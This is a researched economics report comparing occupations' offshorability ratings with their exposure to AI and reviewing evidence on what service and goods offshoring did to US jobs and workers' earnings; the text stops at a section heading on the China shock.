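The table below shows Blinder's index and the Microsoft score for 14 occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues publish a score for every occupational group, so one scale covers all the rows. However, each occupation gets its group's average; welders, for example, have the score for all metal and plastic workers. Blinder did not rank non-offshorable jobs against one another, so the six in the table tie for last place. A rank of 1 is the highest, and tied occupations share the average of their places.

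| Group | Occupation | Offshorability | AI score | Rank, offshorability | Rank, AI | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Computer programmers | 100 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 5 | 12.25 |
| Both | Data entry keyers | 100 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6 | 20.25 |
| Both | Editors | 93 | 0.38 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | Bookkeeping clerks | 84 | 0.24 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Offshorable only | Sewing machine operators | 75 | 0.05 | 5 | 14 | 81 |
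| Offshorable only | Welders | 70 | 0.10 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Offshorable only | Team assemblers | 65 | 0.11 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Offshorable only | Cabinetmakers | 57 | 0.12 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Exposed only | College teachers | 0–25 | 0.31 | 11.5 | 3 | 72.25 |
| Exposed only | Tour guides | 0–25 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 2 | 90.25 |
| Exposed only | Retail salespersons | 0–25 | 0.30 | 11.5 | 4 | 56.25 |
| Neither | Child care workers | 0–25 | 0.16 | 11.5 | 8 | 12.25 |
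| Neither | Nurses | 0–25 | 0.13 | 11.5 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Neither | Janitors | 0–25 | 0.08 | 11.5 | 13 | 2.25 |

No AI score in the table falls between 0.16 and 0.24, so a dividing line anywhere in that gap produces the same four groups.

Group averages hide some overlap between the two ratings. Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, score 95 for offshorability. Their AI score would be only 0.06, because the statistics group them with mostly hands-on health care jobs. The average for computer occupations probably also understates programmers' exposure, since programmers score far above the rest of their field on Anthropic's measure.

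The Eloundou ratings cover single occupations and match Blinder's more closely among the highest-rated jobs. Seven of the occupations rated most exposed in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* also appear in Blinder's study under the same or nearly the same name: programmers, proofreaders, telephone operators, mathematicians, database administrators, correspondence clerks and court reporters. Blinder gave the first six offshorability scores between 75 and 100. He rated only court reporters non-offshorable, and theirs is also the AI score that fell sharply when Mouchel and colleagues rated the occupation again.

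Factory jobs rated as offshorable also get low scores on other measures of AI exposure. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which scores the tasks in job advertisements, puts textile and garment pressers among the ten least exposed occupations, with a score of 0.057 out of 1. Blinder gave them 75 for offshorability, the same as database administrators.

### How closely do the two lists match?

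The closest published comparison is in *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), by Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues. They had three open language models rate, from 1 to 5, how well AI, including language models, image-processing systems and robots, could perform each O\*NET task. They then compared the scores with an offshorability index by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, rather than Blinder's. The correlation was positive and statistically significant, but much lower than the correlation with the Felten index. With nearly 800 occupations, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant. The paper plots the correlation with offshorability but doesn't give its value in the text.

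A rank correlation can be worked out from the table instead. The squared gaps in the last column add up to 422. With *n* = 14 occupations, the standard formula gives

1 − 6 × 422 / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 2,532 / 2,730 = 0.07.

Correcting for tied ranks lowers this to 0.03. By either figure, knowing how offshorable one of these 14 jobs is would not help predict its exposure to AI.

A sample this small proves very little. Even if the occupations were a random draw, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.5 in either direction. They are not a random draw, and because the table has several examples of each of the four combinations, it would show a correlation near zero whatever the pattern in the economy.

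A different list of occupations shows a much stronger relation. Blinder published a table of the 22 largest occupations that he had scored, each with more than 300,000 workers. Leaving out computer support specialists, which have two scores, the same calculation with Microsoft's group scores gives a rank correlation of 0.61. But the list omits nearly all the non-offshorable jobs, including the college teachers and shop assistants who weaken the relation in the smaller table. Most of the remaining variation is between clerical and computer jobs, which score high on both ratings, and factory jobs, which score lower on both. The result shows a real pattern within offshorable work, but it does not cover the 93 million jobs that Blinder considered impossible to move.

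AI exposure is more closely linked to whether people can do a job from home than to whether it is rated offshorable. *Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher 2024), a preliminary draft, compared the Felten index of AI exposure with a measure of whether people can do a job entirely from home, across 646 occupations. Its equation implies that an occupation with an AI score of 0, near the middle of the scale, has a 24 percent chance of being a work-from-home job. The chance is 73 percent at a score of +1 and 4 percent at −1. Across 22 broad groups of jobs, AI exposure accounted for three quarters of the variation in how many jobs in each group people could do from home.

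Remote-work ratings differ from Blinder's mainly in leaving out factory workers, who can't do their jobs from home. Of the 59 occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable, only two belong to the government's production group, and one of those is programming machine tools. The offshoring and AI lists overlap in this top category. They match poorly in the next one, which includes software engineers and accountants but also most of the country's factory workers.

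### Where the work happens and what it consists of

Whether a job can be offshored depends on where it must be done, while its exposure to AI depends on the tasks it involves. A welder must work next to the metal, but the metal can be in Mexico. A welder there can do everything an American welder can, including the physical work, which a language model can't do.

College teaching is exposed to AI even though Blinder rated it non-offshorable. He accepted that lectures could probably be delivered electronically, but gave the job that rating because "we believe (or is it that we hope?)" that the result is much worse than teaching in person. Much of a professor's week goes into reading, explaining and writing, and AI can help with all of these. Teaching in person protects professors from competitors abroad, but it doesn't keep AI out of those tasks. Tour guides are in a similar position, since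 a chatbot can tell the history of a cathedral but can't lead a group through it.

Skills data show the same division. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) compared the importance of various skills in 744 occupations with how much people used Claude for that work. Programming had the strongest positive correlation, at +0.46, while operating and controlling equipment had a correlation of −0.46. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* found that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to score lower for dull, dirty or dangerous work, even when compared only with others in the same broad family.

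Programming is rated both offshorable and exposed to AI because it passes both tests, as do data entry, bookkeeping and proofreading. For this kind of work, both ratings come close to measuring how much of the job an employer could send out and get back as files. Office work is also the only part of the offshoring record with much bearing on AI, because what happened to the factory jobs in Blinder's estimate is evidence about trade in goods.

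Both methods arrive at about a quarter of jobs partly by coincidence. Blinder counted millions of factory workers whom the Eloundou ratings leave out, and the Eloundou total includes occupations that Blinder thought were safe from offshoring.

The boundary between the groups can also move. Current exposure scores mostly reflect what language models can do, so welders' low scores are weak evidence of what robots can do. Blinder expected more jobs to become offshorable every year as communications improved, but he left out breakthroughs such as a system that can write a working program from a short description.

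### Who does these jobs

Offshorable and AI-exposed jobs also differ in who holds them. Blinder's index was almost unrelated to pay or education, since offshorable jobs range from actuary to sewing machine operator. Workers exposed to AI earn more than average. Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT came out to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who have none. The exposed group earned 47 percent more on average, and its share of women was 16 percentage points higher. About 17.4 percent of exposed workers had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of unexposed workers.

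These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast with offshoring. Blinder's correlation leaves out most cooks, cleaners and cashiers, because he did not score their jobs in detail. Massenkoff and McCrory compare the most exposed workers with cooks and dishwashers, and omit everybody in between. If Blinder had compared programmers and accountants with office cleaners, he would also have found a large pay gap.

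Other AI scores give a weaker link with pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 for several recent measures, and a negative correlation for an older measure of automation. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 when they weighted occupations by employment. They suggest that earlier studies found a stronger link partly because they weighted all occupations equally. Retail sales workers, for example, are numerous and badly paid, and they score 0.30.

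The gap in exposure between low-paid and high-paid workers also depends on the data used. Using the Eloundou ratings, Mouchel and colleagues found an average exposure of 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio rose to 4.9 when they used their own ratings, adjusted to match Claude use. People who use Claude at work tend to have well-paid office jobs, so measures based on their conversations make exposure look more concentrated among the well-paid than measures based on capability do.

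Exposure nevertheless rises with pay on all of these recent AI scores, whereas Blinder's offshorability index shows no relation to pay. Well-paid programmers are fairly typical of the workers most exposed to AI, but they were only one of many kinds of workers whose jobs looked offshorable.

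## Did the jobs rated offshorable disappear?

Most jobs rated offshorable did not disappear. In the decade after Blinder's ranking, the most offshorable occupations lost a small number of jobs, and the next tier gained many more. But researchers had no reliable count of the jobs that moved abroad, so they had to infer the effect of offshoring from the number that stayed. That number does not show how many jobs there would have been without offshoring.

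### Forecasts and estimates of potential

In the 2000s, some researchers forecast how many jobs would move abroad, while others estimated how many could. Forrester made the best-known forecast, predicting in 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would go abroad by 2015. Goldman Sachs also made forecasts, as did Robert Atkinson and Howard Wial in a Brookings study. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how many jobs could move, as Blinder did. Garner (2004) reviewed several of these figures for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in *Offshoring in the Service Sector*. Others appear in a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*.

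| Source | Kind of estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2002 | Forecast | US service jobs moved by 2015 | 3.3 million |
| Forrester, 2004 | Forecast | US service jobs moved by 2015 | 3.4 million |
| Goldman Sachs | Forecast, upper limit | US service jobs moved within ten years | 6 million |
| Atkinson and Wial | Forecast | Jobs moved from 246 metropolitan areas, 2004–2015 | 2.2% |
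| Bardhan and Kroll | Potential | US service jobs that could move | 14 million (11% of all jobs) |
| Blinder | Potential | All US jobs that could move | 29–38 million (22–29%) |

Forrester's figure is about a tenth of Blinder's, but the two do not conflict. Blinder pointed out that Forrester was projecting how many jobs would actually move offshore, and that the number that could move was several times larger.

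Garner explains how Forrester's analyst, John McCarthy, reached the total. McCarthy assessed 505 service occupations on whether workers had to deliver the service locally, whether people abroad had the skills, how well technology supported the work, and how clearly companies had defined the process. He then rated each occupation from 1 to 5 by how quickly he expected its jobs to leave. At level 2, he expected 1.5 percent of jobs to go by 2005, 3.5 percent by 2010 and 8 percent by 2015, or 8,000 jobs in an occupation with 100,000 workers. The percentages were McCarthy's judgment, and he used the same ones for every occupation at a given level.

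In 2004 Forrester estimated that 315,000 jobs had moved offshore by the end of 2003, and it raised its forecast for the end of 2005 from 588,000 to 830,000. About 181,000 of the 830,000 would be related to information technology (IT), according to Amble (2004), so Forrester expected nearly four-fifths of the losses to fall on other office workers.

Even the full forecast of 3.4 million jobs over 12 years, or a little under 300,000 a year, was small by the standards of the US labor market. Garner cites an estimate by Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, that about 31 million US jobs disappear every year, about 15 million of them longer-term losses. Offshoring could still have greatly affected a few occupations if most of the losses were concentrated in them.

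### Warnings to programmers

Programmers had already faced a much worse prediction. Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, first visited India in 1989 and saw a large, educated, English-speaking workforce eager for the work. His 1992 book *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* predicted that American programmers would disappear by the end of the decade. Instead, Datamation later wrote, nearly every trained programmer in the United States had a job as the 1990s ended, and many employers no longer asked for a degree.

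Yourdon returned to the subject in his book *Outsource* after the technology boom collapsed, but his forecast was milder. He told Datamation that most research firms expected 10 to 30 percent of technology jobs to go overseas and that none expected 80 percent of programming jobs to disappear. He thought the bottom 10 to 20 percent of the workforce would suffer most. He also worried that companies were sending abroad the simple jobs where new graduates and retrained workers would otherwise have started.

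Patterson, then president of the computing society ACM, was the best-known skeptic. An ACM task force had found that most credible studies projected that 2 to 3 percent of US IT jobs would move abroad each year, or about 20 percent over a decade. Patterson accepted this estimate but argued that it was alarming only if no new jobs appeared. US IT employment had grown 17 percent between 1999 and May 2004, although offshoring had presumably already begun. Average IT pay had risen by about 4 percent a year, twice the rate of inflation.

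Patterson also blamed rumors about offshoring for driving students away from computer science. In surveys of new college students, the share who planned to major in it fell from 1 in 30 in 2000 to 1 in 75 in 2004. The end of the technology boom probably put off some students as well.

### The first counts

In one of the earliest comparisons of actual employment, Garner used Bardhan and Kroll's list to divide service jobs into those at risk of offshoring and those at low risk, then measured how employment in each group changed between 2000 and 2002.

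| Service occupations | Jobs in 2000 | Change by 2002 | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 14.2 million | −218,000 | −1.5 |
| Low risk | 96.4 million | −252,000 | −0.3 |

If the at-risk occupations had shrunk only as fast as the others, they would have lost about 37,000 jobs. The other 181,000 jobs they lost, about 90,000 a year, are a rough estimate of the losses offshoring could have caused. The annual figure is close to two estimates that Garner cites. McCarthy estimated that 103,000 service jobs moved in 2000, and the economist Mark Zandi estimated that about 75,000 were lost a year between early 2001 and late 2003.

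Garner did not attribute the whole gap to offshoring. The at-risk occupations may have been more sensitive to the 2001 recession, or their industries may have been adopting new technology faster. A count of lost jobs also leaves out jobs that a growing company creates abroad without dismissing anyone at home. But sending some support work abroad may help a company win contracts that keep its other American workers employed.

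Official layoff data were even less useful. From 2004 the BLS asked employers whether they had moved laid-off workers' jobs abroad, but only if they had at least 50 workers and had laid off at least 50 of them for more than 30 days. The data would miss a bank that replaced 40 programmers with a team in Chennai, or one that dismissed ten programmers every few months or left vacancies unfilled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the series therefore captured factory closures better than the loss of service jobs. In the third quarter of 2012, it recorded more than 100,000 workers in mass layoffs. Employers said that fewer than 1,600 of them had lost their jobs because work moved, and that less than 1 percent of these jobs had gone abroad.

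The Cato Institute challenged Blinder with employment data for 22 large occupations from his own paper. Employment in them rose 7.7 percent overall between May 2002 and May 2005, and 18 of the 22 grew. The main exception was programming, where employment fell nearly 15 percent. But Blinder had rated five of the 22, including stock clerks and general managers, as hard to offshore or non-offshorable. Those five made up about a third of the jobs, so their growth is not evidence that offshorable jobs were safe.

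Moncarz and colleagues at the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 160 service occupations as susceptible to offshoring. According to the Congressional Research Service, employment in these occupations grew slightly faster between 2001 and 2007 than service employment as a whole, and wages rose faster too. But in the 33 occupations rated most susceptible, both jobs and wages grew more slowly than average. Fifteen of the 33 were office support jobs, such as bookkeeping clerks, and 11 were professional and related jobs, including programmers.

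### A decade of job growth against Blinder's scores

The fullest test is Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), written when he was chief economist of Upwork, a website through which companies hire freelancers. He matched Blinder's offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations, using job counts from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. If offshoring had removed jobs on a large scale, occupations with higher scores should have grown more slowly. Ozimek found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth.

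Ozimek checked the result in several ways, and none produced a statistically significant relationship. He ran the analysis with large occupations weighted more heavily and with all occupations counted equally. He gave the non-offshorable jobs, which Blinder had left unranked, a score of 25, then repeated the analysis without them. Where a survey category combined several of Blinder's occupations, he averaged their scores, and in one version he dropped any category whose occupations had different scores.

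A New York Times report excerpted by Marginal Revolution gives totals for the top two categories. Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable. Over the decade, 15 of them added jobs and 11 lost jobs, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000. Data entry shrank, for example, while the number of actuaries grew. The next category, which Blinder called offshorable, gained more than 1.5 million jobs. US factory employment fell over the same period, so most of that gain probably came from office jobs such as software engineering and accounting.

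By these totals, the top category did a little worse than the phrase "no relationship" suggests. It had 8.2 million jobs in 2004, so a loss of 200,000 would be about 2 percent if the 26 occupations held nearly all of those jobs, and about 5 percent if they held half. Total US employment grew by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2017, so the most offshorable jobs fell behind the rest of the economy. The 33 occupations at the top of the BLS list had also fallen behind.

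Both results are consistent with a modest loss of jobs to offshoring, concentrated in the occupations that were easiest to move. They are also consistent with no loss to offshoring, because software could have eliminated many of the same jobs. For example, a company that lets customers fill in their own forms online needs fewer data entry keyers in any country.

### What the test could have missed

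Ozimek's method could detect a collapse in offshorable jobs, but it could easily have missed losses on the scale that Forrester predicted. Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons. If their growth over a decade typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points, a comparison of 26 occupations with the other 388 would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a gap of less than about 12 points would not be statistically significant. McCarthy expected a level-2 occupation to lose only 8 percent of its jobs by 2015.

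The test also lacks a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without offshoring. If employers send 20,000 of an occupation's 100,000 American jobs abroad while rising demand creates 25,000 new ones at home, the survey shows growth of 5 percent. Without offshoring, the occupation might have grown by 25 percent, or by less if some of the new demand existed only because foreign labor made the service cheaper. This matters most for programming and other computer work, because demand for that work was growing quickly.

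The decade Ozimek studied included the recession of 2007 to 2009, which affected jobs at both ends of Blinder's scale. Construction, which is non-offshorable, still employed fewer people in 2017 than in 2007, and this would make offshorable jobs look better by comparison. But many factory workers, whose jobs Blinder rated offshorable, were also laid off, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing office jobs only with other office jobs would have avoided much of this problem.

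Ozimek's main test counted jobs but did not measure pay. Wages grew slowly in the 33 most susceptible occupations on the BLS list, which suggests that competition from abroad may have held down pay in some of them.

His employer, Upwork, also had an interest in the result. It earns money when companies hire remote workers, at home or abroad, so a report that remote work was harmless to Americans was good for its business. Anyone can repeat the comparison of Blinder's scores with job growth, because it uses public data. The parts about freelancers are harder to check because they rely on Upwork's own records and surveys.

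Blinder estimated how many jobs could move offshore over "a decade or two", not how many would, and Ozimek's data cover only the first decade. But Blinder also expected service offshoring to become a major phenomenon, perhaps a new industrial revolution, and urged the BLS to consider offshorability in its job projections. Ozimek's result suggests that Blinder's scores would not have made those projections more accurate.

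Blinder conceded part of the point. He told the New York Times, in a remark that Governing reprinted, that he had "missed the boat" by assuming the huge gap in labor costs would send the work to India and not to South Dakota. He added that people who worried about offshoring in 2007 had not thought much about the other costs of moving work.

### Remote, but still in the country

Blinder's scores did predict which jobs people would start doing from home. Census data show that the share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Ozimek found that the 2017 share was significantly higher in occupations with higher offshorability scores, and that it had risen most over the previous decade in those with the highest scores. Unlike the result for job growth, this one was highly significant in all his models.

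Only about one worker in twenty worked at home in 2017, according to the census, so working from home can't be the main reason that tens of millions of offshorable jobs stayed in the country. That figure understates remote work, however, because it leaves out people who work remotely some of the time or from places such as coworking spaces. In a 2019 survey that Upwork helped to commission, 9.5 percent of workers worked remotely all the time and another 26.6 percent some of the time. Ozimek also suspected that many people in offshorable jobs had moved to satellite offices or outside contractors.

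Ozimek argued that companies with a free choice often prefer Americans. US clients on Upwork can hire from almost any country, but they hired more freelancers from the United States than from anywhere else. In a later paper, *U.S. Remote Workers in a Global Economy*, he analyzed about 2.1 million hourly contracts from 2020 and 2021. American freelancers earned about 80 percent more per hour than others with similar ratings in the same category of work (a difference of 0.59 in log hourly pay). Clients outside the United States and Canada also paid Americans about 61 percent more.

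The premium was largest in sales and marketing, where it helps to know American customers, and among the smallest in IT and engineering. Foreign freelancers therefore seem to be closer substitutes for American programmers than for American marketers, which fits the top score Blinder gave programming. But the premium is also roughly what a client could save by hiring abroad, so a larger one may give clients more reason to do so. These were freelance contracts, and a company choosing where to put a permanent team might weigh the same gap differently.

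### Since the pandemic

The pandemic made remote work common and revived the fear that office jobs would move overseas. US job postings open to remote workers became much more common in 2020, then declined but stayed well above their pre-pandemic level, according to *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026). If a company could run for a year and a half with its programmers at home, it could presumably run with them in another country. Baldwin, who had warned of a rapid upheaval in office work before the pandemic, advised people who could do their jobs from home to "be very scared". Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, estimated that about 15 percent of US service support jobs, including software development and customer service, could move overseas within the decade, as Fortune (2023) reported. Like Blinder's figure, this was an estimate of how many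 jobs could move, not a count of jobs that had.

Baldwin's research was less alarming than his advice. In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel (2021) estimated how many newly remote jobs would go to "telemigrants", people who work from home in another country. They treated this work as trade in services and calculated the number of workers by dividing the value of that trade by the average wage. For example, if a country imports $10 billion of these services and the average foreign worker earns $20,000, the trade represents 500,000 telemigrants.

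Baldwin and Dingel predicted the growth of telemigration with a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. In this model, a modest fall in barriers produces only a modest rise in trade. If remote work raised imports by a fifth, the 500,000 telemigrants in the example would become 600,000. Because trade in these services started from a low base, they concluded that telemigration posed little threat to service workers in rich countries.

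They were not sure the standard model was right, since its assumptions rule out tipping points, so they built a second model with a different assumption about which tasks each country does relatively well. In that model, a small fall in costs could produce a very large increase in service exports from low-wage countries. They did not show which model describes the real world, but Thier (2022), in *Remote work could be the reason you don't have a job in 10 years*, cited their paper for the view that telemigrants would "inevitably" take over remote tasks.

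Nobody appears to have repeated Ozimek's comparison with data from after 2019. The closest study is *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs and economists from the Upjohn Institute and the University of Minnesota. They used online professional profiles to track employment at US-based companies with more than 50 workers. Between 2019 and 2024, these companies' workforce abroad grew by 32 percent and their US workforce by 16.7 percent.

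The difference came entirely from jobs that suit remote work, which the researchers identified from the share of job postings that offered it.

| Type of job | Growth abroad, 2019–2024 | Growth in the US, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Well suited to remote work | 48.7% | 34.2% |
| Poorly suited to remote work | 28.6% | 28.9% |

Pay mattered too. For every 10 percent by which foreign pay for a role fell below American pay, employment in that role grew about 13 percentage points faster abroad than in the United States. This fits the idea that companies hire abroad to save on wages, and it is clearer evidence of offshoring than anything in Ozimek's data. Yet the remote-friendly jobs that grew fastest abroad also grew faster in the United States than other jobs, so Ozimek's method, which looks only at domestic job growth, would have shown no sign of offshoring.

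Revelio's figures suggest that about 28 of every 100 employees at these companies worked abroad in 2019. Growth of 32 percent raises that number to 37, whereas growth at the US rate would have raised it to about 33. The difference, about 4 jobs for every 100 the companies had in 2019, is a rough estimate of how many jobs might otherwise have been in the United States. Some of the workers abroad serve local customers, as consultants often do, and were never likely to be hired in the United States. Profile data may also exaggerate the growth if more people in countries such as India and Pakistan have been putting their careers online, although Revelio adjusts its data to make them representative.

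Work also kept moving within the United States. ADP Research's *Long-distance work and domestic offshoring* uses payroll records to show that the number of people who work in a different metropolitan area from their manager has risen sharply since early 2020. *Long-distance work and compensation*, also from ADP Research, reports that companies have increasingly kept their most valuable jobs in the most expensive cities and placed rank-and-file jobs in cheaper ones. Blinder had not expected jobs to move to cheaper parts of the country, such as South Dakota.

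The OECD paper *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (2024) concluded that the future of offshoring was highly uncertain, because remote work meant more jobs could be moved abroad while governments were calling for jobs to return. In Revelio's data, the share of employees abroad rose steadily until early 2022 and has grown more slowly since the middle of that year.

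## What did offshoring do to the workers it reached?

Imports of services from China and India barely changed the average pay of American white-collar workers, but they pushed some into lower-paid occupations, and those workers lost about 15 percent of their earnings. Imports of Chinese goods did more damage, and it lasted much longer in towns that depended on factories. AI exposure is highest among the kinds of office workers affected by service offshoring, but AI could affect far more of them, and sooner.

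### What a job count leaves out

Ozimek's job counts can't show what happened to the people who held the jobs. An occupation can keep growing while employers send some of its jobs abroad, and the new jobs at home may go to other people. Some displaced workers may find similar jobs within weeks, while others may take worse jobs or spend months out of work.

A job count can also exaggerate the harm. Liu and Trefler (2011) pointed out in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* that displacement does little harm to a worker who immediately finds another job at the same pay. Earlier research suggested that many workers don't. Liu and Trefler cite one study in which displaced workers suffered long-term losses of as much as 25 percent. In another, five years' experience in an occupation raised pay by 12 to 20 percent, an advantage that workers may lose when they leave it. In Liu and Trefler's own data,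 white-collar workers who left an occupation exposed to service trade had a 7 to 10 percent chance of becoming unemployed, and those who became unemployed were out of work for about 16 weeks.

### White-collar workers who changed occupation

Liu and Trefler first tried to measure these costs in 2008. They used the Current Population Survey, a government survey that interviews many of the same people in March of two consecutive years, to see whether a person had changed occupation, lost work or earned less a year later. They matched these records to data on what US firms paid unrelated firms in China and India for each type of service. The payment data leave out work that firms moved to their own offices abroad.

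Liu and Trefler's first findings were reassuring. In *Much Ado About Nothing* (2008), they followed 158,291 workers between 1996 and 2006, 24 percent of whom were in occupations exposed to service trade. They also counted services that Americans sold to China and India, which create jobs at home. They estimated that if trade in both directions grew for nine years as fast as trade in business and technical services had, exposed workers would change occupation 2 percent less often and earn 1.5 percent more. The time they spent unemployed would hardly change.

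Liu and Trefler later replaced this paper with one that reached a less positive conclusion. They now separated workers who switched up, to an occupation that usually pays more, from those who switched down. They ranked occupations by pay, after adjusting for workers' education, experience and other characteristics.

In a later draft, *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2017), Liu and Trefler applied the new method to 38,719 workers in white-collar occupations that Blinder had scored above 50 for offshorability. About half of the workers had a college degree. Liu and Trefler linked each occupation to a type of imported service, such as financial analysts to financial services. Then they tested whether workers were more likely to switch down when imports of that service from China and India had grown, controlling for exports, domestic demand and investment in information technology.

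Each increase of one log point in imports, a rise of about 170 percent, raised the chance of switching down within a year by 1.9 percentage points. Imports of business and technical services were growing by 0.18 log points a year, or 1.8 over a decade, which multiplies them about sixfold. Over the decade, this growth raised the share of workers who switched down by an estimated 1.9 × 1.8 = 3.4 points, from 21 to 24.4 percent. Liu and Trefler chose this group of services because it was growing fastest, so the estimate applies to heavily exposed workers.

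The estimates changed considerably before the final version, Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*.

| Effect of ten years of rising service imports | 2011 version | 2017 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching down | Up 17% | Up 16%, from 21% to 24.4% of workers | From 21% to 28% of workers |
| Switching up | Up 4% | Up 0.7 points, not significant | From 17% to 23% of workers |
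| Becoming unemployed | Up 0.9 points | From 3.0% to 3.9% | From 3.0% to 3.5%, imprecise |
| Earnings | Down 2.3% for those who kept their occupation | Down 2.3% on average | Down 1% on average |

In the final version of Liu and Trefler's paper, service imports moved almost as many people up as down. The measured switching rates are too high because the survey sometimes codes the same job differently from one year to the next. Liu and Trefler argue that these errors should not vary with imports, and so should not distort the estimated effect of imports on switching.

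Average earnings fell by only 1 percent, but workers who switched down lost 15 percent and those who became unemployed lost 47 percent. The average fell so little partly because other workers switched up, gaining 12.7 percent by Liu and Trefler's 2017 estimate. By a rough calculation, an extra 7 percent of workers switching down lowers average earnings by about 1 percent, an extra 6 percent switching up raises them by about 0.8 percent, and an extra 0.5 percent becoming unemployed lowers them by 0.2 percent. The net fall is about half a percent, and slower pay growth for people who stayed in their occupations could account for the rest.

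The 15 percent figure is the loss from moving to a lower-paying occupation for any reason. Liu and Trefler estimated it by comparing people who switched with similar people who stayed. They found that imports made these moves more common but did not increase the loss from each one.

Part of the loss may also come from differences between the people who switch and those who don't. In the 2017 draft, people who switched down moved to occupations that paid about 22 percent less than their old ones, after adjusting for workers' characteristics, but their own pay fell by only about 13 percent. Some of them may have been earning less than others in their old occupation, or may have suited the new one better. When Liu and Trefler adjusted for such hidden differences in 2011, they found no statistically significant effect of switching on earnings. With a different method in 2017, they again found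 a loss of about 15 percent.

If service imports were increasing job switching, switching should have risen faster in tradable white-collar occupations than in non-tradable ones, such as selling insurance. Liu and Trefler looked for this in 2017 and did not find it, which is a more serious reason for caution. Something else may have kept people in tradable occupations and hidden the effect, but the estimates may also reflect differences between services that have little to do with trade.

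The survey also follows each person for only a year, so it can't show whether someone who switched down recovered. A 47 percent fall in annual earnings partly reflects weeks without pay. Sixteen weeks out of work would cost about 31 percent of a year's earnings even if the next job paid the same.

### Which white-collar jobs grew

Rosario Crinò's *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment* (2007) studied jobs instead of individual workers, but in enough detail to separate the occupations that gained from those that lost. It used data on 58 white-collar occupations in 144 US industries between 1997 and 2002. Over that period, imported services grew from 2.5 to 5.4 percent of the average industry's spending on inputs other than energy. Crinò estimated how employment in each occupation responded to this share, then calculated how many jobs there would have been in 2002 if the share had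 stayed at its 1997 level.

Offshoring raised employment by 2 percent, or about 49,000 jobs, in occupations where the average worker had at least a bachelor's degree. It lowered employment by 0.1 percent in the middle education group and by 0.4 percent, or about 62,000 jobs, in the least educated group. The net loss across the three groups was about 16,000 jobs. White-collar employment in the sample fell by 1.4 million over the same five years, so offshoring explains only about 1 percent of the decline.

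Within each of these groups, offshoring reduced employment in the occupations that were easiest to trade, those with routine tasks, little face-to-face contact and output that workers can send electronically. It reduced the number of accountants but increased the number of lawyers and management analysts, so a college degree protected workers only partly. The published version, *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment* (2010), extended the data to 2006 and found the same two patterns.

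Crinò estimates that a 1 percent rise in service offshoring lowered the employment of computer programmers by about 0.025 percent. Offshoring rose by 116 percent, which implies a loss of roughly 2 to 3 percent of programming jobs. The number of programmers in the sample fell by 26 percent, or 104,000, in a period that included the end of the technology boom. By this estimate, offshoring caused about a tenth of the fall.

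The job counts behind these figures are not very reliable. In the same data, the number of management analysts more than quadrupled in five years and the number of computer hardware engineers fell by 79 percent. The BLS changed its classification of occupations in 1999, and Crinò had to match the old categories to the new ones by their descriptions, which probably explains the most extreme changes. Crinò also warned that the estimates for each occupation hold only for small changes in offshoring, but offshoring more than doubled.

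Crinò attributes the gains to projects that become affordable when routine work is cheaper. A Virginia software company, Information Management Consultants, wanted to develop software for biotechnology firms but could not afford to do all the work in the United States. It went ahead once its Indian subsidiary could write most of the code, and eventually employed six engineers in the United States for each one in India. This is only one company, and an American who would otherwise have written the code may not have been qualified for the new American jobs.

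### Displacement against output

In *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, Wright (2013) measured two opposing effects of offshoring on employment, though in factories rather than offices. He studied 464 US manufacturing industries between 2001 and 2007, as they bought more of their parts and materials from China. Offshoring displaces workers because a factory needs fewer of them for each unit it makes. It also lowers production costs, so the industry can sell more and hire more people.

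For each percentage-point rise in the imported share of an industry's parts and materials, direct displacement reduced its production workers' hours by 0.29 percent. But the industry's output rose by about 1 percent, and the hiring that followed made up for 69 percent of the loss, leaving a net fall of 0.09 percent. Over the whole period, Wright attributed a net loss of 69,000 production jobs to offshoring, about 6 percent of the 1.2 million that disappeared.

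The extra output raised employment of managers, engineers and other non-production workers by 0.25 percent for each point of offshoring. As in Crinò's results, the gains went mostly to better-educated workers, and new openings in departments such as sales do little for laid-off machine operators.

Wright also reports that offshoring raised total employment by 2.6 percent, but this is hard to reconcile with the separate results for production and non-production workers. Production workers, who made up 71 percent of the workforce, lost 69,000 jobs, or about 0.6 percent, while non-production employment rose about 0.75 percent. Together, these changes imply that total employment fell by about 0.2 percent. Either way, offshoring had a small effect on total employment.

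### Why the China shock was worse

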